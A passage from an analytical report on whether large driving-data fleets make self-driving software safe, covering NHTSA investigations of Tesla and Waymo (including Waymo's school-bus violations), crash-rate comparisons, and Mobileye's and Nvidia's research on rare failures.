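| 6 February 2025 | One | Improved the response to moving gates with a network that estimates which space around the car is occupied |
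| 20 November 2025 | One | Added object detections from a separate neural network |

The first four updates followed two crashes in snowy parking lots, where the software had not detected that snow covered the forward cameras. The updates help the car detect when it can't see, which Tesla's software allegedly failed to do in the glare and fog crashes, but they don't help it see through snow. Responding to lost visibility is much easier in a parking lot, because the car can stay where it is, while a car at 70 miles an hour has no equally safe response.

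The last two updates changed the perception system. A network that estimates occupied space can help a car avoid a gate arm or a bollard without first identifying it. But adding a network is a design change, and NHTSA does not say what data Tesla trained it on or whether Tesla used recordings from Summon sessions.

NHTSA closed the case on 3 April 2026 because incidents were rare and mild. Owners had used Summon millions of times. Even with only two million sessions, 159 incidents would be about one in 12,500, though some owners who scraped a bumper probably never reported it. The closing summary links the updates to just three incidents, two in snow and one at a garage gate, and gives no collision rates from before and after, so we can't tell how much Tesla's changes helped.

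### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that was displaying its stop signals, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on 17 October after a media report of the incident. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, so NHTSA considered earlier incidents of the same kind highly likely (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

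The Austin school district had better evidence than a bystander's video because cameras on its buses had been filming Waymo's cars since the first day of term. The district had fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues a software release with a new way of predicting what other road users intend; most cars have it by mid-September |
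| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring finds the first known case of the fault |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a software fix in all affected cars |
| 20 November | Austin's school district reports 19 violations since August, five of them after 5 November |
| Early December | Waymo collects data on the district's buses in a four-hour session |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
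| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Two more incidents in Austin |
| Early March | The district has issued 25 tickets to Waymo |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a new query into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo explained the failure in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the August release, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off. By this account, the car had detected the bus and initially responded correctly. The fault lay in how the software weighed one rule against another, so more pictures of school buses would not have helped.

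The fault was also a regression. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the August release, although the older feature already existed. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but that driving could not have revealed a fault introduced in August. Koopman makes the same point about miles driven before a new fault appears in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

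Waymo's own monitoring worked fairly quickly, and the company began installing a fix six weeks after the first case it knew of. This somewhat supports the weak claim about fleets, since engineers with complete logs could identify the cause within weeks.

### What the November fix achieved

The fix did not end the violations. Austin ISD's lawyers wrote to Waymo in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that five of the 19 violations had happened after the company's assurance of 5 November. One car had driven past a bus moments after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during school-bus hours, but Waymo refused.

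Those five violations are weaker evidence against the fix than the letter suggests. The district's videos run from 19 August to 14 November, as FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reported. Waymo did not finish installing the software until 17 November, so some or all of the five cars may still have been running the old version.

The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in March that the district had issued Waymo 25 tickets since August, so about six violations came after mid-November. That is roughly one every two school weeks, down about 70% from 1.5 a week before. Waymo claimed "material improvement" in a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The figures are consistent with that claim, but not with the problem being solved.

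The fault described in the recall report may account for only some of the violations. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, so at least seven of Austin's first 19 violations were not linked to it.

The December recall added no new software, since its remedy was the November update. The new effort that month was the data session, for which the district provided a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars. Waymo said it was collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests that its engineers also wanted to improve how the cars read the bus's signals. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport department, said that two or three more violations followed. According to an opinion piece in School Transportation News, Waymo updated its software a couple of weeks after the session,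 and violations continued after that update too.

This is the only one of the three cases with a public record of a developer collecting data to fix the failure. In that staged collection, two cars spent only four hours among parked buses, without the traffic and crossing children of a real stop. The continued violations are therefore weak evidence of what thousands of recordings from ordinary streets would have achieved.

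Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". His remark is the reverse of Musk's slogan about fleet learning. When all the cars run the same software, a fix reaches every one of them, but until then ticketing one car does not change how the others drive.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

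The incident on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is investigating the Austin incidents as HWY26FH007, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children on a road with two lanes in each direction. Other drivers passed the bus. The car then sent Waymo's remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An employee in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out.

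A person therefore contributed to the violation by giving the wrong answer. But the School Bus Fleet headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the NTSB's preliminary account, because the board has not yet determined the probable cause. The software also contributed, because it needed help with a bus that was flashing red lights in clear daylight and then acted on an answer that its own camera images could have shown was wrong.

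Better perception might have made the question unnecessary, but more training data for the car would not correct the employee's mistake. That would take changes to staff training, the video that staff see or the rule for when the car may proceed. If Waymo used such answers as labels without checking them, a wrong "No" could train the next network to classify active signals as off.

Six vehicles passed the bus that morning, five of them with human drivers. Austin's cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, so Waymo accounts for a tiny share. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, Waymo believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers at this task. Koopman roughly calculated that Waymo was perhaps ten times worse, and the School Transportation News opinion piece put it at 65 times worse per vehicle.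 A robotaxi covers many more miles a day than a private car, so a comparison per vehicle exaggerates the difference. Encounters with stopped school buses would again be a better denominator. NHTSA asked Waymo for its number of encounters in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), but the answer is not public.

### The record since March 2026

NHTSA closed PE25013 in November 2026 and replaced it with a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix. In Austin, by contrast, only about six of 25 tickets came after mid-November 2025. NHTSA must therefore be counting many incidents that did not lead to a ticket in Austin. The agency's total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's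 *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

The fix may have had some effect even though most of the incidents came after it. Nearly three times as many school weeks passed between the fix and the new query as between the start of the 2025 school year and the fix. If the pre-fix incidents on NHTSA's list all came from that autumn, most incidents could fall after the fix even if the weekly rate had dropped by 60%. Waymo also expanded to more Texas cities in early 2026, which exposed its cars to more buses. But NHTSA had asked for incidents from the previous three years, and if its list includes many older ones, the comparison looks worse for Waymo.

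By early December, no school district had published a count for the school year that began in August 2026. The closest available evidence is Waymo's statement in November that it had received no school-bus citations since March, which St-Pierre (2026) also reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*. If Austin's cameras and ticketing worked as before, that means about 24 school weeks without a ticket. The rule of three then puts the rate below about one every eight weeks, with 95% confidence, compared with 1.5 a week in autumn 2025.

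This would be a large improvement, and it would mean the failure continued after the first fix but became less common within the school year. But the statement covers only citations, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting one. NHTSA's query should eventually show how many incidents happened after March.

### Why some failures are easier to fix

The more often a failure occurs, the sooner a developer can tell whether a fix works. As with the crashes at emergency scenes, a developer needs about 49 failures from before an update to detect reliably that the update has halved the rate. Complaints about unexpected braking came in at 140 a month in early 2022, and at that rate 49 arrive in about 11 days. At 1.5 violations a week, 49 take 33 weeks, which is most of a school year. Waymo can replay old recordings instead of waiting, but replay would not have shown how its remote staff would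 answer.

Examples of the software going wrong were scarce, but Waymo's cars could have recorded school buses every school day. A shortage of school bus examples is therefore an unlikely cause of the failure.

Drivers feel unexpected braking at once, and pressing the accelerator flags the moment for Tesla. Owners also usually find out when their car has hit a bollard. A passenger in a robotaxi may not know that the car should have waited, and the car on 12 January had nobody in it. Koopman notes that most of the reports came from Austin because its buses had cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on someone seeing the car.

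This difference also affects which failures appear to fade. We judge the unexpected braking mainly by complaints, which stop when owners lose interest, whereas Austin's cameras film every bus stop whether or not the public is paying attention. Without the cameras, the school-bus failure might have dropped out of the news in autumn 2025, making the November update look successful. If NHTSA had camera footage of the unexpected braking, that problem might appear to be declining more slowly.

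The more dangerous a failure is, the rarer it must become before it counts as fixed. NHTSA closed both Tesla cases largely because the hazard was low, and said each time that closure was not a finding that no defect exists. A 70% drop can be good progress on sudden slowdowns, since a few a year are tolerable, but still be inadequate for cars driving past children on the road, where even a few cases are too many.

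For a serious failure, a robotaxi company can also restrict where or when its cars drive until the software is ready. Waymo added weather limits and updated its maps in 2026 after its cars drove into standing water, according to a recall notice from NHTSA (2026). It also restricted freeway driving after a separate fault with closed construction zones, according to another NHTSA notice. Such limits protect people immediately, but the resulting drop in incidents is not evidence that the software has improved. Waymo refused to suspend service during school-bus hours, so the later Austin figures do reflect how its cars behave around buses.

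The right response to a shadow on an empty highway is to keep driving, wherever the car is, but the right response to a school bus depends on the lights, the stop arm and, in many states, whether a barrier or median divides the road. Surrounding traffic can be a bad guide, as it was on 12 January. Koopman expects end-to-end learning to struggle with rare situations that have their own rules, though he does not claim that this caused Waymo's incidents. Recordings can give a network examples of many combinations of bus, road and signal, though some will include drivers passing illegally. In the case Waymo explained, its engineers also had to resolve a conflict between two instructions they had given the car, to keep out of a bus's way and to stay stopped while the bus's lights were flashing.

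## Whether the largest fleet has the best driving record

In January 2026, Musk wrote in a comment on Nvidia's self-driving plans that safe unsupervised driving needs "roughly 10 billion miles of training data" because "reality has a super long tail of complexity", CleanTechnica reported. In 2016 he had estimated six billion. Tesla's public counter of FSD miles stood at about 7.3 billion that January and passed ten billion in May. Daily mileage had risen from 14 million to 29 million since the start of the year, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). By then Musk expected unsupervised driving in private owners' cars in the last quarter of 2026 at the earliest. In early December those cars still needed a supervising driver.

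The total distance driven with FSD is a poor measure of Tesla's training data. It includes every version of FSD, even early ones that failed often, and leaves out manual driving, which supplies many of Tesla's clips.

### Tesla's driverless service

Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Ys, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). Tesla began removing these observers on 22 January 2026, when the counter was at roughly 7.5 billion miles. Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without them by August. Neither product visibly changed when the counter reached ten billion miles, since some robotaxis had lost their supervisors months earlier and private cars still required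 human supervision.

On 3 September 2026 Tesla started commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. That day NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified the car under federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October the agency estimated that Tesla had about 1,000 robotaxis, including both Model Ys and Cybercabs. By late November Texas had 1,107 registered Cybercabs, but riders had logged only 518 of them (Hale, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, 2026).

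The newest federal crash reports run to the end of September. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, on a blog critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) counted 43 robotaxi crashes in these reports since July 2025. Nineteen happened with an observer in the car and 24 without one. The cars without an observer had driven nearly two million miles, so they crashed about 12 times per million miles.

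Whether a robotaxi fleet's crash rate is worse than that of human drivers depends on how many of its crashes were trivial, because robotaxi companies must report minor incidents that a private driver would ignore. In *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of 736 crashes involving highly automated cars between 2021 and 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of them. Their results imply that human drivers in the same areas had about four police-reported crashes per million miles.

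If 22% of Tesla's 24 crashes were serious enough that they would normally have been reported to the police, its rate would be 2.6 per million miles, about a third below the human rate. If all of them were, its rate would be three times the human rate. Tesla's rate is higher than the human rate if more than about eight of the 24 were that serious. The true share is probably above 22%, since NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in June 2025 and many of the most trivial incidents no longer count.

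Motorhead mentions one driverless crash with an injury. It is probably the one in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, in which a car in Dallas hit a pothole at 29 miles an hour and a passenger reported seeking medical care. One injury crash in two million miles is 0.5 per million, with a 95% range from almost zero to about 2.8. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 per million, so this early figure favours Tesla, provided there were no other injuries. For serious injuries, the human benchmark is about one crash in five million miles, and Tesla has not driven far enough for a comparison.

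The trend is unclear too. The driverless cars had three crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Mileage was growing quickly, so the rise may not show the deterioration that Motorhead infers. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* put Tesla's driverless total at one million miles when the Cybercab service began. If that figure was current, the cars drove nearly as far in September as in all the months before, and the crash rate fell from about 18 to 6 per million miles. The rate fell by less, or not at all, if Tesla had passed one million some weeks earlier.

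In five of the 43 crashes, a remote employee was driving the car. According to four of the five reports, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed by itself. These collisions show that the software sometimes cannot finish a trip, but they aren't evidence that it steers badly. Motorhead found no case of remote driving among more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon.

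The Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reported that four happened in driverless service at about five miles an hour or less, and that the two with injuries happened during faster tests with a driver. NHTSA is also considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis sped in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes.

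### Tesla's published crash rates

In May 2026, Tesla reported that customers' cars had one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD on, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver, an eightfold difference. Carscoops, citing The Verge, gave the FSD figure as 5.5 million miles.

A common criticism is that customers use FSD mostly on highways, where crashes are less frequent per mile than on city streets. Suppose highways are four times as safe per mile as other roads and make up 30% of ordinary driving. An average driver with one major collision per 660,000 miles would then have one per 905,000 miles on FSD's mix of roads, which was 58% highway in October 2026. Tesla's advantage would shrink from eight times to about six, so under these assumptions road type explains part of the gap but not most of it.

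The comparison group probably matters more. The American average includes teenagers, drunk drivers and old cars without automatic emergency braking, while FSD users drive fairly new cars and probably include few teenagers. Tesla partly addresses this by comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas, against which its advantage in minor collisions was roughly twofold. We can't attribute the whole drop from eightfold to twofold to the change of comparison group, because the two figures cover collisions of different severity. The comparison with manually driven Teslas also favours FSD somewhat, because drivers choose when to switch it on and may take over in heavy rain or at a confusing junction.

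Critics also dispute which crashes Tesla counts. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active within five seconds before impact, so, contrary to one complaint, a driver who grabs the wheel at the last moment does not remove the crash from FSD's record. NHTSA uses a longer window of 30 seconds. Electrek objects that Tesla counts crashes differently from how they are counted in the national data it uses for comparison.

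In federal reports, Motorhead counted 950 crashes with airbag deployments in Teslas using driver assistance from January to September 2026. Customers drove about 7.3 billion miles on FSD over those months, if they kept driving 29 million miles a day after April. That gives one such crash per 7.7 million miles, which is in the same range as Tesla's figure. The comparison is crude because the crashes are American and seem to include some on Autopilot, while the mileage is worldwide and for FSD only. But it gives no sign that Tesla leaves out most of its severe crashes.

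Motorhead also reports that these crashes rose by 186% in a year on city streets and by 160% on highways, faster than mileage did. It adds that Tesla's own reports show a decline in miles per collision. Some decline would have occurred even if FSD's crash rate on each kind of road had stayed the same, because the share of miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42% between the reports of November 2025 and October 2026. Under the assumptions used above, that shift alone would raise the overall crash rate by about 9%.

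Even a perfectly matched comparison would measure how FSD and its supervising driver perform together. That is the right measure only for a customer deciding whether to use FSD.

### Waymo's record

Waymo has about 3,000 cars, while Tesla has more than a million with FSD. Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, and they drive in limited areas that the company has mapped in detail. By the end of June 2026, they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver and were adding more than four million a week. Tesla's driverless total through September is about what Waymo's cars cover in half a week.

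Waymo compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same counties, regardless of who was at fault. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most and raises the human injury figures to account for unreported crashes.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
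| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The breakdown by crash type is more informative about perception, because a car that fails to detect an obstacle will hit a fixed object, a pedestrian or a vehicle crossing its path. Waymo had two single-vehicle injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 72. It had seven injury crashes with pedestrians instead of 93, and 15 with other vehicles at intersections instead of 404. The smallest improvement was in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 instead of 169. In many of these, another driver probably ran into the Waymo car, since Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of hitting another vehicle from behind was 91% below the human rate, but its rate of being hit from behind was only 40% below.

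Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used public crash reports and offers the data for download. An earlier version, covering 56.7 million miles, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections, according to Waymo's summary.

The IIHS study is independent of Waymo except for the mileage, which the company supplied. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents, then removed those on private property, those with the automation off and those that weren't really crashes. All three authors judged the remaining reports. They counted 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. There were 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. The study didn't add estimates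 of unreported crashes to the human totals.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives crash rates 76% below human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% below in San Francisco, but 4% above in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Waymo has since reached 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there.

Waymo's advantage has stayed nearly constant as its mileage has grown. It reported 82% fewer airbag crashes at 127 million, 220 million and 271 million miles. Waymo (2026) presents this consistency as a strength because the company added airports and its first results from Atlanta over the same period. Harder roads could have offset an improvement in the software. Still, the reduction did not visibly grow while mileage more than doubled, which is what we would expect if further progress comes slowly.

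Waymo cannot correct for driving at safer or more dangerous hours because human mileage by time of day is not available, and none of the cities in its comparison gets much snow. Quartz (2026) adds that catastrophic crashes are too rare for firm conclusions. Waymo had about three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58, which is a clear difference despite the small numbers. Its death rate is harder to judge. Waymo has only just covered about the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need even if it had no deaths, and measuring the rate precisely would take billions.

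Waymo's cars have repeatedly passed stopped school buses, which shows that a low crash rate doesn't mean the company has dealt with every known failure. These violations hardly affect the crash totals because they rarely end in a collision.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

Tesla's end-to-end software has had trouble with situations much more ordinary than the long tail. On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened PE25012, an investigation covering about 2.88 million cars, into FSD running red lights and entering lanes of oncoming traffic. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people.

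In six of the crashes, a car ran a red light at an intersection and collided with other vehicles. Some cars had first stopped completely. Other reports describe FSD crossing double yellow lines, turning the wrong way onto a road past warning signs, or going straight from a turn-only lane.

By 3 December NHTSA had 80 reports, made up of 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and four media reports. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for monthly mileage with FSD on and a timeline of each crash, including what the software had perceived and what it planned to do. The timelines would show whether the software misread a light or read it correctly and then made a bad decision. Tesla's reply was due on 19 January 2026, according to EVMagz, but the public has not seen it. CBT News listed the investigation as active in 2026, and no report of a recall or closure had appeared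 by early December.

Red lights are among the most common things a car encounters, so a shortage of recordings can't explain the failures, though particular layouts may still be rare. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where the failure seemed to be repeatable, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with it. Fleet learning is supposed to work this way, with repeated failures at one place leading to a fix. But NHTSA doesn't say whether Tesla retrained the network or corrected its map data, or whether the fix helped at similar intersections.

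The investigation is only partial evidence about the end-to-end generation because it also covers versions Tesla called "FSD (Beta)", some of which had hand-written driving rules, and NHTSA has not published a breakdown by version. The reports are not enough to calculate a failure rate. If customers met one traffic light per city mile, 80 incidents in 3.7 billion city miles would be about one per 46 million lights, but most drivers who brake in time probably don't report it to NHTSA.

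*A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports a later death that is even harder to classify. A Model 3 with driver assistance on ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man, but the federal record doesn't show whether the driver was using Autopilot or FSD.

### What the two records can settle

Tesla has by far the larger fleet, but Waymo's record without a human driver is far better documented. The companies differ in too many other ways for this comparison to measure the value of data.

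| | Tesla's robotaxis | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras | Cameras, lidar and radar |
| Detailed maps | No | Yes |
| Driverless miles | Nearly 2 million, to September 2026 | 271 million, to June 2026 |
| Main source of road data | Customers' cars, with over 10 billion FSD miles | The company's own cars |
| Remote staff | Can drive the car | Advise the car |

Lidar could account for much of Waymo's low rate of pedestrian crashes, because it measures distance directly and works in the dark. Detailed maps give a car the locations of traffic lights and turn lanes in advance, which would help with the errors in PE25012. Waymo also checks each release against published safety criteria before its cars use it, and it can keep them off roads they handle badly. Waymo might do even better if it had Tesla's recordings, and Tesla might do worse if it had fewer of them.

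The comparison shows that safe driverless operation does not generally require ten billion customer miles, and that a fleet of Tesla's size is not enough by itself to produce the best record. Waymo started with 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020, and its injury crash rate was far below human drivers' over its first 50 million driverless miles, one two-hundredth of Musk's figure. It also relied on test drivers and billions of simulated miles, but not on millions of customers. A defender of Musk's figure could reply that he meant driving almost anywhere with cameras alone, a harder task than Waymo's.

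That reply suggests a large fleet is most likely to help when a company enters new cities. *Cybercab Scale-up* (Paxton, 2026) describes Tesla's strategy as a bet that end-to-end learning will let it enter more cities than Waymo, and faster. Customers already use supervised FSD across the country, far outside Waymo's areas. If their recordings give Tesla a head start, its robotaxis should have low crash rates from their first months in a new city. Waymo has set a high standard here too, with 87% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in its first 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. Outsiders can't make the same calculation for Tesla until it publishes driverless mileage by city.

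## What driving implies for the claim that more data makes AI robust

Tesla's bet that it can enter new cities quickly reflects the wider belief that a general AI learning method becomes reliable with enough data and computing power. Driving is a useful test of this belief because rare errors matter so much on the road and some of them appear in public crash records.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the AI researcher Rich Sutton concluded from 70 years of research that general methods which exploit growing computing power beat methods built on human knowledge. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go programs later combined search with learning from games against themselves. Statistical learning replaced hand-made descriptions of vocal tracts in speech recognition and of edges in computer vision. Sutton argued that built-in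 knowledge helped at first in each field but later held back progress.

Applied to driving, the lesson is that engineers should train one large network on everything and keep increasing the scale, as Tesla began to do with FSD version 12, rather than write rules for fire engines. Scaling laws make this look likely to work, since average error falls steadily as data grows. Tesla adds that only a large volume of real driving covers what engineers cannot list or simulate in advance, which is a good argument for collecting recordings.

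But Sutton's essay is about computation, so it only partly supports the case for a fleet. A Go program can play itself as often as its computers allow, and the rules of the game determine who won. Pedestrians don't follow fixed rules like these, so a driving system has to learn what they will do from recordings or from a simulator built on recordings. Sutton's argument also depends on computation getting exponentially cheaper, whereas road data grows only as fast as people drive.

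### Mobileye's case that scaling is too slow

Mobileye supplied the perception system for the first Autopilot cars. Its *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) reports daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles. Mobileye co-founder Amnon Shashua and his colleague Shai Shalev-Shwartz nevertheless argue that collecting more data is too slow a way to make errors extremely rare.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua have argued since 2016 that relying on more data can be impractical. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016) described cases in which an end-to-end system needs exponentially more examples than one divided into meaningful parts. In *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), they argued from scaling laws and put the exponent relating error to data at less than 0.1. They calculated that cutting error from one in a hundred to one in a million would take about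 10^40 times as much data.

That figure depends heavily on the exponent. They cite Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 study of language models, but the exponent that study fitted for data was close to 0.3, and it applies only to the loss above a floor that no amount of data removes.

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Data needed to cut error 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | 10^40 times |
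| 0.188 | Path error in Zheng and colleagues' driving study | about 10^21 times |
| 0.3 | Roughly Chinchilla's fit for language models | about 10^13 times |

All three are out of reach, because a fleet ten times as large, driving for ten years instead of one, collects only 100 times as much data. The weaker step is inferring failures on the road from error in these formulas. A planned path that is 20 centimetres off rarely causes a crash, and text is too unpredictable for a language model's error ever to reach one in a million. Waymo's record also shows that good safety does not require extremely large amounts of driving data.

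Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, also tried to explain why exponents are so small. Many ordinary scenes have more than one right answer, since a driver could safely merge now or wait, but a recording shows only one choice. Such scenes keep pushing the network's connections back and forth even after it has learned the correct odds. Over T training steps, these pushes add up to random drift that grows with the square root of T. A rare type of scene with probability p pushes in a consistent direction about pT times. If the inputs have d dimensions, then

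signal ÷ noise ≈ pT ÷ √(T/d) = p√(Td)

The network learns the rare type once this ratio reaches about 1, which takes T ≈ 1/(d·p²) steps. A type ten times rarer therefore needs 100 times as much training. If frequencies follow a power law with exponent s, error falls as T^(−(s−1)/(2s)), with half the exponent of the unseen share in the earlier calculation. For s = 2, cutting error tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times if one sighting of each type were enough.

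This derivation describes a toy network with a single hidden layer. Nine in ten of its examples are of one common type, whose labels are effectively random. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct an ideal solution in which the neurons for rare cases do not respond to the common type, so common examples would add no noise to those neurons. The drift should then matter mostly before the network has learned to tell rare cases from common ones. They conjecture, without proof, that deep networks fare worse.

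Under the formula, a maker can also cut the number of steps 10,000-fold by raising a rare type's share of the training set 100-fold. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua themselves list mining rare events from large fleets as one way to strengthen the signal. Tesla's data engine does this too, so Tesla and Mobileye disagree less about collecting data than their slogans suggest.

### Average error and the worst scenario

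Ordinary training minimises the average error, which a rare failure hardly affects. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a motorcyclist lying in the road after a fall. If one training scene in a million shows this and the network always misses the rider, fixing the failure lowers the average error by 0.0001 percentage points. Cutting failures in ordinary scenes from 0.10% to 0.09% lowers it by about 100 times as much.

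The alternative to minimising the average error is to minimise the largest error on any example. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, compared the two aims and noted that minimising the average is more popular partly because it is convenient to do with a few examples at a time. Boosting, an older family of methods, comes closer to minimising the largest error by giving more weight to the examples a model gets wrong and training again. It works badly on driving data when a label is wrong, because it then concentrates on an error that is not real. It also cannot go beyond the examples already in the training set.

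Mobileye's proposal, scenario boosting, takes the worst case over kinds of scene and the average within each kind:

minimise over θ: max over s of the average error on G(s)

Here θ stands for the network's connections, s for a scenario described in words, and G(s) for varied examples of that scenario. Averaging over these examples removes the effect of one odd frame but keeps a failure that persists across many fallen riders.

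Taken literally, the formula gives a scenario that occurs once in ten billion miles the same weight as one that occurs daily, so a maker would still have to weight scenarios by frequency and harm. Cameras also can't capture the necessary information in some scenarios. If glare completely hides a white van, the formula's maximum will remain at that scenario however long the network trains.

### How Meteor looks for failures

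Mobileye built Meteor, an AI agent that searches recorded driving, for this purpose. A vision-language model first describes each clip in about 120 words, scores it for visibility, rarity and complexity, and records details such as weather and road type. Engineers or the agent can then search millions of hours of footage by text, by similarity to another image or by these scores.

Mobileye's agent, Meteor, starts from errors that the current driving model makes on its training set and proposes a cause. In one example, the model seemed to need a visible head, torso and legs before it gave enough weight to a pedestrian. Meteor searched for clips of people with their feet hidden by a car bonnet, people in draped clothing and torsos without visible legs, then ran the driving model on them. If the model's error on such clips is clearly worse than average, the agent accepts the hypothesis and sends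 the clips to training. When there are too few recordings, a companion tool, Genario, generates artificial scenes and varies the light, the weather and the position of the obstacle.

Unlike a trigger that looks for one object, this method automates finding what several failures have in common, a step that people do in much of Tesla's published procedure. But an error on the training set is visible only where the label is right, so if the model misses an overturned trailer that nobody labelled, the miss doesn't show up as an error. In addition, an error is reproducible in Mobileye's framework only if the agent can name it, and some failures may depend on pixel patterns that have no name.

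Mobileye sells driving technology to carmakers and has an obvious interest in the conclusion that choosing data well matters more than collecting more of it. It published the two essays and the product announcement on the same day, 27 May 2026. Mobileye explains why its Meteor tool should work, but doesn't show how well it works, because none of the three documents gives a failure rate from before and after its introduction.

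### Reasoning in place of missing examples

Nvidia's marketing page *What are the best platforms for training a self-driving model* recommends models capable of causal reasoning, together with simulated scenarios, for handling rare situations outside a model's training experience. Nvidia's Alpamayo models, which write out their reasoning, are an example of such models.

In Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the version that reasons had about 12% less path error on difficult scenes than a version trained on paths alone. In 75 simulated scenarios, the share in which the car left the drivable area fell from 17% to 11%. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, well within the margin of error. Excluding close encounters that weren't the car's fault, the distance driven between events hardly changed. Reasoning clearly helped the model plan, but evidence that it prevented collisions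 was weak.

The same work shows that a better explanation does not guarantee a better action. When Nvidia rewarded the model only for good reasoning, its reasoning score rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the match between its words and its driving dropped from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for consistency raised the match to 0.85.

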